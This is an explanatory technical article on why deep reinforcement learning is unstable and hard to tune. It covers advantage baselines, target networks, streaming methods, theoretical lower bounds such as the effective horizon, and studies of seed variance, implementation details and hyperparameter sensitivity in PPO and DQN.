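The noise can be large even in a one-step problem. Suppose two actions give rewards of 10 and 11, and the agent chooses each half the time. If the update used the raw reward instead of $\hat{A}$, it would multiply the reward by one half, because each action has probability one half. The better action's score would go up by 5.5 when the agent chose that action and down by 5 when it chose the other. The average change is +0.25, which is in the right direction, but each individual change is about 20 times as large. The agent would need about 440 samples to reduce the typical error in the average to 0.25.

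Subtracting the average reward of 10.5 from each reward makes every push +0.25, which removes the noise. This is why PPO uses advantages. In a longer task, however, a critic has to learn what to subtract, and chance events later in the episode still affect the estimate.

Step size is another problem. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change in the weights can greatly change the policy. For example, if an input has the value 100, raising its weight by 0.05 adds 5 to an action's score. With two equally likely actions, that raises the action's probability from 50% to over 99%. The agent then collects almost all its data from that action.

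### When a policy stops finding useful data

Unlike a supervised learner, an RL agent sees only the results of its own actions. Irpan theorizes that a policy that happens to find good examples early improves quickly, while one that misses them becomes increasingly confident that nothing else works.

One of Irpan's examples is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In one run, it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that a burst of force produced a backflip and slightly more reward. By then, sliding along on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. In another task, random initial weights made a robot arm apply extreme forces and spin at high speed. It would have needed several unusual actions in a row to stop and find a better behavior.

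The random seed can therefore change the result even when the code and settings are identical. Irpan also cites a published experiment on a version of HalfCheetah with rarer rewards, in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward.

### The standard remedies and their settings

A replay buffer, the memory of past experience, makes RL data more like a shuffled dataset. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order can push the weights the same way many times in a row. Random samples from a large memory are more varied, and their errors partly average out. But someone has to choose the memory size, the batch size and when learning should begin. Prioritized replay also needs a setting for how strongly to favour surprising experiences. Another drawback, van Hasselt and colleagues note, is that replay makes learning more off-policy, because the samples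 come from older policies.

A target network, a separate and older copy of the network, reduces the moving-target problem by holding the target still for a while. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a single network, each update changes both the prediction and the target, and the two changes are correlated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of DQN refreshing the copy every 10,000 steps.

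A target network still doesn't stop the weight from growing in the two-state example. While the copy stays fixed at some value $w'$, the live weight moves towards $1.98w'$. If it gets there before the next refresh, $w$ nearly doubles with every copy, so it grows much more slowly but never stops growing. The refresh interval also has to be tuned, because frequent copying brings back the moving target and infrequent copying means learning from old estimates. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which performance was sensitive to this choice.

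Double Q-learning reduces overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the best next action and another to evaluate it. In the two-action example, an independent second set would have an average error of zero instead of 0.5. DQN's version chooses with the live network and evaluates with the target network. Because the target network is an older copy of the live one, their errors are related and some bias remains. This version adds no new setting to tune, but it still depends on the refresh interval. TD3 adds a second critic instead of reusing the target network this way.

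Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the two benefits by reversing the roles, so that the older network chose the action and the live one evaluated it. This reduced overestimation, but the evaluation kept changing as the live network trained. Soft divergence fell from 61% of runs to 33%, and was lower still in the versions that took their values from a target network, so both overestimation and the changing evaluation contributed to it.

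Clipping limits how much a single sample can affect the network. PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, and other algorithms clip rewards or prediction errors. Each method needs a limit, and a fixed limit may suit one scale of reward but not another. Sharifnassab and colleagues clip errors at 20 times their typical recent size, so the limit adjusts to the task. Performance hardly changed when they removed this clipping in a test, but they still expect it to help on other problems.

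An entropy bonus keeps a policy from becoming certain too early. Once an action's probability in a state falls to 0.001, the agent tries it about once in a thousand visits to that state and rarely gets the evidence that would make it more likely again. If the bonus has too small a weight, the agent may stop exploring, and if the weight is too large, the agent keeps acting randomly after it has found a good policy. SAC can adjust the weight automatically, but someone still has to choose the level of entropy it aims for.

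### Learning without stored experience

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested the standard algorithms DQN, SAC and PPO without their buffers, so that they had to learn from each experience as it arrived and then discard it. Across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, median scores were close to those of a random policy, even with the best of 30 configurations for each task. The algorithms learned again when the researchers restored their buffers and batches. The main test removed both stored experience and averaging over batches, so it can't separate their effects.

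Their own method, Stream-X, replaces the buffer with several other stabilizers. It rescales observations and rewards, normalizes the signals inside the network and begins with most connections set to zero. It also limits each weight's movement. Let $u$ be the proposed change to a weight, and let $m$ be the size of the largest recent proposal, a record that fades over time. The optimizer moves the weight by roughly

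$$\alpha \times \frac{u}{m}$$

Because $m$ is always at least as large as the current proposal, no weight can change by more than the learning rate $\alpha$ in one update.

Stream-X often performed as well as algorithms that learn from batches. It still has settings, but each version used the same ones for all its tasks. Elsayed and colleagues still needed different versions for different kinds of action, with Stream-Q for Atari and Stream-AC for the control tasks.

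Sharifnassab and colleagues went further by choosing each step according to its effect on the prediction. For the simplest value update, the learning rate is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\eta}{\lVert \nabla_w V(s_t) \rVert^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the fraction of the current error to remove. If the prediction is very sensitive to the weights, the step becomes smaller. This makes updates more predictable but doesn't stop the target from moving. In the two-state example, the gradient is 1, so the learning rate is simply $\eta$ and $w$ still grows.

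The method worked well with one group of settings for each family of benchmarks. It was also less dependent on reward scaling than Stream-AC. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, removing the scaling cut Stream-AC's average score from 4,898 to 558, but the new method's fell only from 5,513 to 5,423. However, removing observation normalization cut the new method's score on Humanoid from 6,227 to 718. Training on another task, Finger-turn, was unstable with many random seeds until the researchers chose smaller steps.

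Discarding each experience after one update also wastes information. In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) call agents that learn this way "notoriously sample-inefficient". They get more from each frame by also training the network to predict its own future internal representations. Adding this task directly made training unstable, so they had to modify the updates again, but the modified method outperformed earlier streaming methods on three groups of games. Robots remain harder to train this way. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) describes streaming methods as inefficient at learning tasks such as four-legged walking from scratch, and instead pretrains its policies in simulation with batches.

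### Learning without target networks

PQN, an algorithm from Gallici and colleagues, removes both the target network and the large replay buffer. Instead of storing old experience, it gets varied data by running many copies of the environment at once. It also normalizes signals inside the network. They proved that this normalization, with a penalty on large weights, makes bootstrapped learning converge if the network is wide enough, though not necessarily to the correct values. The combination also kept learning stable in a test on Baird's counterexample, a small problem that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a classic case of divergence.

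With an extra 100 million frames, PQN matched Rainbow's median Atari score and trained up to 50 times as fast. Adding back a buffer of a million experiences left the final performance unchanged but made training about six times slower. PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 games and was weakest in games that are hard to explore. It benefits greatly from running many simulators in parallel, which someone training a single physical robot can't do. It also has its own settings, including the number of environments and how far ahead its targets extend before bootstrapping.

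*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces ALBUM, an offline RL method that also works without a target network. It learns state values and action values together under a single objective, instead of repeatedly fitting a network to targets made from its own estimates. ALBUM needs only one critic, while two strong competitors, ReBRAC and FQL, did worse without their target networks and second critics. But ALBUM learns from a fixed log, so its data don't change as the policy improves.

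## Does theory rule out one efficient algorithm for every problem?

Theory does rule out one efficient algorithm for every problem, but the best-known proof also applies to image classifiers, so it can't explain why RL is worse off. The more useful results concern how much an algorithm must assume about a problem to learn efficiently. RL needs stronger assumptions than supervised learning.

### No free lunch

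The "no-free-lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm does well on every problem. Suppose a system must sort ten objects into two categories and has seen the correct labels for five. The other five could have any of 32 combinations of labels. If all 32 are equally likely, a guess about any one of these objects is right in 16 cases and wrong in 16. Every algorithm therefore gets half of them wrong on average, however it uses the first five labels. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves the theorem for any number of categories and notes that people often use it to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

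Other versions don't average over all problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses a textbook theorem that every learner fails some task that another learner can master. In the version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), the learner has at least a 1/10 probability of getting at least a tenth of cases wrong, even though a perfect rule exists.

Image classifiers can work well despite the no free lunch theorem because photographs aren't labelled arbitrarily. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For almost all possible sets of labels, that program isn't much shorter than the labels themselves, but for the labels people care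 about it usually is, so a learner that prefers simple rules can succeed on a wide range of problems. RL problems come from the same world, so one might expect a single algorithm to succeed on a wide range of them too.

### One dataset, a million classifiers

Suppose someone has to choose among $2^{20}$ classifiers, or about a million. Each labelled picture tests all of them at once, because anyone can check each classifier's answer against the label. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a random sample can be. For $N$ classifiers and $n$ examples, the probability that any classifier's measured error is more than $\epsilon$ away from its true error is at most

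$$2N e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 878$$

So about 880 examples are enough to score a million classifiers. Doubling the number of classifiers adds only about 35 examples.

Supervised learning can rely on one basic method, picking the model that fits the data best. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) call it the only algorithm in the field "to a first approximation". They say interactive problems have no equivalent exploration strategy, because the best one depends on the structure of the problem.

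A trial in RL normally tests only the policy that produced it. As Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, point out, a different policy may soon choose a different action, and the recorded trial doesn't reveal what would have happened next. (POMDPs are MDPs in which the agent can't see the full state.)

### A combination lock

A hypothetical lock has 20 steps, with two choices at each. Only one sequence opens it and earns a reward of 1. Any wrong choice leads to a dead end, where the remaining moves do nothing. There are $2^{20}$ sequences, as many as there were classifiers.

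An agent that sees only the final reward can rule out just one sequence per failed attempt. Even if it never repeats a sequence, it needs 524,288 attempts for a 50% chance of opening the lock. If it chooses sequences at random, it needs about a million attempts on average.

Now suppose the agent can recognise each step of the lock and the dead end. If a choice leads to the dead end, the agent makes the other choice at that step from then on. It makes at most one mistake per step, so it opens the lock by the 21st attempt.

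Foster and Rakhlin use this kind of lock to show that occasional random actions, the way DQN explores, can take time exponential in the number of steps. Systematic exploration takes only polynomial time. One systematic algorithm, R-MAX, assumes the best about actions it hasn't tried, so it tries them. In a deterministic environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps per attempt, it needs at most $S \times A \times T$ steps. The lock has 22 states, counting the dead end and the finish, so R-MAX needs at most 880 steps, or 44 attempts.

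This works because the lock has few states. If every sequence of choices led to a different state, the agent would face about two million states, and recognising them wouldn't help it find the reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that every RL algorithm has some deterministic environment on which it needs at least

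$$T\left(\left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

steps to have an even chance of finding the best policy. That rules out an algorithm that is efficient on every environment.

A supervised learner can avoid its own impossible cases by choosing from a limited list of candidate models, as long as the list contains a good one. A limited list isn't enough in RL. Foster and Rakhlin give the agent a list of possible environments that includes the true one. With a million environments on the list, two actions and at least 20 steps, the agent may still need on the order of a million episodes, whereas a supervised learner choosing from a million classifiers needed 880 examples.

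### Reusing a trajectory

Kearns and colleagues found a way to test every policy on the same sample, using a simulator that can restart from any state. They try both actions from the starting state, then both actions from each resulting state, and so on to the end of the episode. This produces a "trajectory tree", in which each deterministic policy follows one path. The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, as the number of labelled examples did.

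The drawback is the size of each tree. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality again gives about 880 trees for a million policies. But a tree with two actions and 20 steps has about two million nodes, so 880 trees would take roughly 1.8 billion simulator calls. The number of calls doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the branches that a search over policies visits, so each step of the search takes much less computation. They also prove similar results for an agent that can't restart from chosen states and learns from random play. The data needed still grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

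### Why a linear value function isn't enough

Another approach is to assume that values follow a simple pattern, so that experience in some states says something about others. The simplest pattern is linear:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(s,a)$$

Here the agent knows the $d$ features $\phi_i$ and has to find the $d$ weights $\theta_i$. It could do this by solving $d$ equations if it knew the exact optimal values of $d$ suitable state-action pairs. But it sees only a reward and the next state, and to measure an optimal value directly it would already have to act optimally for the rest of the episode.

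*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz et al., 2020) proved that planning can be intractable even when the optimal values are exactly linear in known features and the agent can query a simulator. In the worst case, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features or the number of steps, whichever gives fewer queries. The proof used environments with exponentially many actions, but *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) proved that planning stays intractable when the number of actions is only polynomial in the number of features and steps.

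Learning can also be inefficient when the pattern is only approximate. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) considers features that give roughly correct linear values for every policy, not only the best one. If the errors can be as large as about $\sqrt{H/d}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $d$ is the number of features, the agent may need exponentially many trajectories. With 20 steps and 2,000 features, that is an error of about 0.1.

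Some problems can be learned from a manageable amount of data but require too much computation. An agent can learn from a polynomial number of samples if the optimal values of states and actions are both linear in known features. Kane (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no randomized algorithm can learn in this setting in polynomial time unless NP = RP. Few computer scientists believe that NP = RP, because it would mean that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a deterministic environment where acting well amounts to solving the puzzle. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that the required time is exponential under an assumption stronger than NP ≠ RP. Linear regression,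 the supervised counterpart, needs little data and little computation.

Assuming that more policies have linear values doesn't necessarily make learning efficient. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi (2025) finds that learning remains computationally hard for two important kinds of policy set, even when every policy in the set has linear values. Efficient learning becomes possible if the values of all policies are exactly linear and the agent has a simulator.

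### Structure that makes exploration efficient

A stronger assumption is that the environment's transitions are also linear, so that the probability of reaching $s'$ is $\phi(s,a) \cdot \mu(s')$ for some unknown $\mu$. The Bellman target is then linear for any value estimate, so an algorithm that bootstraps can always represent its own targets. LSVI-UCB, an algorithm for this case, fits these targets and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. The amount of data it needs depends on the numbers of features and steps, but not on the number of states.

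Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, introduced a more general condition. Take a candidate value function $Q$ and a policy $\pi$, and measure how far $Q$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation, on average, in the situations that $\pi$ reaches at step $h$:

$$\mathcal{E}_h(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[Q_h(s_h,a_h) - r_h - \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')\Big]$$

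Now imagine a table of these errors with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate. The environment has Bellman rank at most $d$ if, at each step, every entry is the product of two lists of $d$ numbers, one for the policy and one for the candidate:

$$\mathcal{E}_h(\pi, Q) = X_h(\pi) \cdot W_h(Q)$$

If the agent has tried $d$ policies with independent lists, a candidate value function that has no error on any of them has no error on any other policy. The agent can therefore learn from a limited number of well-chosen policies. It can also use each batch of data to test every candidate at once, just as one batch of labelled pictures can be used to test every classifier. A low Bellman rank therefore restores much of the data reuse that reduces how much data supervised learning needs.

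Foster and Rakhlin work out the rank for several kinds of environment:

- With a table of $S$ states and $A$ actions, it is at most $SA$, which is 44 for the lock.
- If the agent sees images and each image reveals one of a few hidden states, a variant of the rank is at most the number of hidden states. The number of possible images doesn't matter.
- In the linear-quadratic regulator, a classic control problem with linear motion and quadratic costs, it is at most $d^2 + 1$ when states and actions have $d$ dimensions.
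- If the optimal values of states and actions are both linear in $d$ known features, it is at most $2d$.

Bilinear classes generalise the low Bellman rank condition slightly and extend it to agents that learn a model of the environment. But no known condition holds for every learnable problem. Foster and Rakhlin describe another condition, coverability, which requires a single distribution over states to cover the states that any policy reaches. Neither coverability nor low Bellman rank implies the other.

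The decision-estimation coefficient was an attempt at a complete answer. Suppose the agent has an estimate $\hat{M}$ of its environment and a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments that might be the true one. It picks a probability distribution $p$ over policies, and an adversary then picks the true environment $M$:

$$\min_p \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D^\pi(\hat{M}, M)\Big]$$

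Here $f^M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $\pi_M is the best policy there. $D$ measures how much the data from $\pi$ would differ between the two environments, and $\gamma$ (not the discount factor) is the weight on $D$. A small coefficient means that whenever the agent performs badly, it at least gets data it can use to correct its estimate.

In the lock with no useful states, suppose the agent estimates that no combination works. If it spreads its attempts evenly, it has a one-in-a-million chance of learning otherwise and loses almost all the reward. The coefficient therefore stays near 1 until $\gamma$ is on the order of a million.

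*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves that a small decision-estimation coefficient is necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples. It also gives one recipe, Estimation-to-Decisions, for any class of environments. However, the amount of data proved necessary doesn't quite match the amount proved sufficient. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) narrows this gap but leaves the part due to the data needed to estimate the environment. Foster and Rakhlin still listed closing that remaining gap as an open problem in September 2026.

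Estimation-to-Decisions is in one sense a general-purpose RL algorithm, but someone has to give it a class of possible environments that contains the real one, and it has to solve a min-max problem over that class in every round. Foster and Rakhlin acknowledge that provably efficient exploration algorithms for RL "have not made their way into practice in any robust form". They suspect that learning from scratch may be too hard, and see pretrained models as one way to relax the problem.

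### The effective horizon

The problems people want to solve may be easier than the worst case. PPO and DQN explore largely at random, which should take exponentially long in the worst case, yet they learn to play many games.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether any theoretical measure could predict when PPO and DQN succeed. They assembled BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic environments made from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid puzzles. To calculate each measure exactly, they listed every state and transition, which required limiting episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. They then ran both algorithms for five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

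In 104 of the 155 environments, the best action was also the one that would be best if the agent moved at random afterwards. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

The researchers built a simple algorithm, GORP, around this observation. At each point in an episode, it tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions and finishes each one with $m$ random playouts. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average result. This takes

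$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

steps. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives GORP an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, with two actions, one step of lookahead and eight playouts, $H$ is 1 + 3 = 4.

In the combination lock, random playouts almost never reach the reward, so the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct choice earned a reward, the effective horizon would barely grow with the length of the episode. Delaying all those rewards until the end would not lengthen it, because the playouts also run to the end. By this measure, a delayed reward is much less of a problem than one that random play rarely finds.

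The first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved this environment in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than $10^{25}$ steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared five formulas. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps in environments the algorithm solved. Accuracy is the share of environments in which the formula correctly predicted whether the algorithm would succeed.

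| Basis of the formula | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Systematic exploration ($SAT$) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Random episodes needed to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

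The effective horizon ranked environments by difficulty about as well as PPO's and DQN's results predicted each other, with a correlation of 0.77. Its accuracy is less impressive for DQN, where always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time and two older formulas reached 85%. The accuracy figures also use whichever cutoff worked best on these same environments. The predicted number of steps was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, which is too inaccurate for planning how many steps to train for.

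A practitioner also can't easily calculate the effective horizon in advance, because that requires a full table of the environment. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) had to approximate it even for environments with at most 122 states.

### Later tests

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to environments with random outcomes. The paper used versions of the BRIDGE environments in which each action had a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. GORP solved only 26 of the 155 environments because it learns a fixed sequence of actions. Its successor, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the results and then applies a few rounds of Bellman updates. SQIRL solved 69 environments, DQN 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments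 that both DQN and PPO solved, and none that both failed to solve.

This is good evidence that PPO and DQN often succeed because a problem needs little lookahead. The researchers tuned SQIRL's lookahead and number of episodes separately for each environment, so the result doesn't make SQIRL a general-purpose algorithm. They present it as a tool for understanding deep RL.

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, got much weaker predictions from the effective horizon. They trained DQN on two kinds of small grid world and on versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. In each environment, DQN saw either an image or a list of numbers describing the same state. They then tried to use the effective horizon and two other measures of difficulty to predict DQN's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with an optimal policy.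 A single linear model for all the environments explained less than a tenth of the variation in regret.

Separate models for each kind of environment explained between 42% and 96% of the variation, but different measures mattered in each. Using images instead of numbers as input made the simplest grid worlds harder for DQN and the two larger games easier. The effective horizon can't capture this difference because it depends only on the underlying states, actions and rewards. In Freeway, the only significant predictor of DQN's regret was whether it received images or numbers.

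## How much do results depend on tuning, and do tuned settings carry over?

The same RL algorithm can succeed or fail on the same task depending on its random seed, network size or implementation. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured these effects for four algorithms, including PPO and DDPG, on simulated robots. When they enlarged PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, leaving the other settings unchanged, its average score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. Each update changed the policy more than 30 times as much with the larger network, so a smaller learning rate might have compensated.

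They also compared three public versions of TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which PPO was meant to improve on. With the same settings, the versions averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

Finally, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that they could have been mistaken for results from two different algorithms. This was only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that such a result is possible but not that it is common. But *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

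### The details in PPO's code

PPO and TRPO both try to keep each new policy close to the last one. PPO does this by clipping, and TRPO does it by limiting the average KL divergence, a measure of how differently two policies choose their actions. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the standard PPO code contained nine other changes that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running standard deviation, normalizes observations, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training.

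To separate the effects, they trained both algorithms with and without such extras. They tuned each version's settings and averaged each result over at least 80 trained agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, no extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

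The standard PPO code includes extras beyond PPO's update rule, and on Hopper they account for most of its 470-point lead over ordinary TRPO. Without the extras, PPO leads by only 99 points, and adding them to TRPO closes 423 points of the gap. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras beats PPO. PPO's update rule does seem to help on Walker2d, where PPO leads by 242 points when both algorithms have the extras, although it is slightly behind when neither has them.

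Engstrom and colleagues also removed PPO's clipping and searched for the best combination of extras. This version scored 2,867, 2,371 and 831, beating PPO with clipping but no extras on all three tasks. PPO without clipping had done terribly in the original tests by Schulman and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues tuned it much more thoroughly, so good settings may do much of what clipping does.

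Clipping also controls the policy less tightly than its formula suggests. The new and old policies are identical at the start of each round of updates, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. The learning rate and the optimizer determine the size of that step, which can push ratios past the clipping limit. In these experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded it. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this is one reason PPO is so sensitive to its learning rate.

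### How many runs does a fair comparison need?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how often results from a small number of runs are misleading. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game in Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 agent steps in each of 26 games. They then drew small samples from these runs to see what researchers with less computing power might have reported.

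Papers on this benchmark usually gave the median score across the games, based on three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that a reliable median needs about 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs on each side, an algorithm compared with itself could appear 20% better or worse. Small samples also bias the median. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human scores 1. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average lead over one rival.

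Results also depend on how researchers score a run. CURL's published results came from a protocol similar to reporting the highest score reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same protocol to DER, a version of Rainbow tuned for short training, and it did far better than CURL's published results. DER also beat CURL when they scored both algorithms at the end of training, so the published ranking of CURL above DER was probably wrong.

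Agarwal and colleagues found similar problems on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently outrank the ones they had supposedly improved on. They recommend reporting uncertainty and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because a useful algorithm has to work with other seeds too. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still warns readers not to treat a single lucky seed as evidence.

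### A measure of sensitivity

More runs give a better estimate of an algorithm's score, but the score may still depend on tuning the algorithm separately for each environment. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this dependence by subtracting the score with the best single setting from the score with separate tuning:

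$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(e,h)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments, $h$ is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the average score with $h$ in environment $e$. Scores are rescaled so that in each environment the 5th percentile of all results is 0 and the 95th is 1.

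Suppose setting A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, while setting B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Tuning separately for each environment selects A in the first and B in the second, for an average of 0.85. Using one setting for both averages 0.6, whether that setting is A or B. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. They varied four hyperparameters: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the weight on the entropy bonus, and $\lambda$, which controls how much the training targets rely on actual rewards instead of the critic's estimates. Five values of each gave 625 combinations. They ran every combination 200 times with each algorithm on each robot, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

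None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that raised the score all rescale the advantages, and all three made PPO more sensitive:

- Normalizing the advantages within each small batch, a common feature of PPO code, raised the score by more than it raised the sensitivity.
- Dividing the advantages by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns raised the sensitivity by more than the score.
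- Putting a lower limit on that divisor, so that a tiny gap can't inflate the advantages, had the same drawback.

The score with the best single setting equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity. If a change adds 0.05 to the tuned score and 0.08 to the sensitivity, the best single setting scores 0.03 lower. The two percentile variants therefore improved PPO only for people who retune it for each robot. Both variants come from DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues designed to run with fixed settings, but this experiment tested them only inside PPO.

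Of the other three variants, the one that compressed the critic's targets with a logarithm lowered the score. The two that rescaled observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

Adkins and colleagues also counted how many of the four hyperparameters someone must tune separately to get 95% of the fully tuned score. For some variants, three were enough. Tuning $\lambda$ helped most in plain PPO, but tuning the critic's learning rate helped most with percentile scaling, so experience with one version may not help with the other.

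The measure depends on the choice of environments. Adding several easy ones, where every setting works, would make any algorithm look less sensitive. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all settings score between 90 and 91, that one point becomes the whole range from 0 to 1. In this study, leaving out any one robot mostly didn't change how the variants compared with plain PPO. But the five robots are similar, and PPO was noticeably sensitive even among them.

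### One setting for several environments

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging each algorithm by its score with a single setting across all environments. A researcher first tries every setting a few times in every environment. To make scores comparable between environments, the researcher converts each one to the share of runs in that environment that did worse. The researcher then picks the setting with the best average and runs it many more times.

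Researchers tested DQN, a variant with a different error measure, and two simpler algorithms without neural networks on six small problems. For DQN they tried eight step sizes (learning rates), the largest 128 times the smallest. No single step size let DQN solve most of the problems. Very few step sizes worked well on both Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, and Puddle World, a navigation problem. A researcher who had tested only Cartpole and two other classic problems, Acrobot and Mountain Car, might have concluded that the step size hardly mattered.

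The DQN variant looked reliable when the researchers tuned it separately for each of the six problems, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random play on two.

In Cartpole, the best step size for DQN depends on how performance is measured. One step size gave the highest average, a smaller one gave the best individual runs, and a larger one best avoided complete failure. With a popular software library's default settings, about 70% of 250 runs scored around 20 and the other 30% around 250, so hardly any runs scored near the average of about 90.

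Tuning separately for each environment also makes small experiments less reliable, because the setting that appears to be best may just have had lucky random seeds. Patterson and colleagues simulated 10,000 papers that compared the four algorithms. With three runs per setting, these papers ranked the algorithms wrongly 54% of the time on one problem and 47% on another. With 30 runs, the error rate on the second problem was still 22%. When the simulated papers used the single-setting method, with three runs for tuning and 250 for the final test, all 10,000 got the overall ranking right. This took about 1,760 hours of processor time, less than separate tuning with ten runs. However, the single-setting method measures how well an algorithm performs with one setting across all the problems, rather than when tuned for each, and its rankings on individual problems were less consistent.

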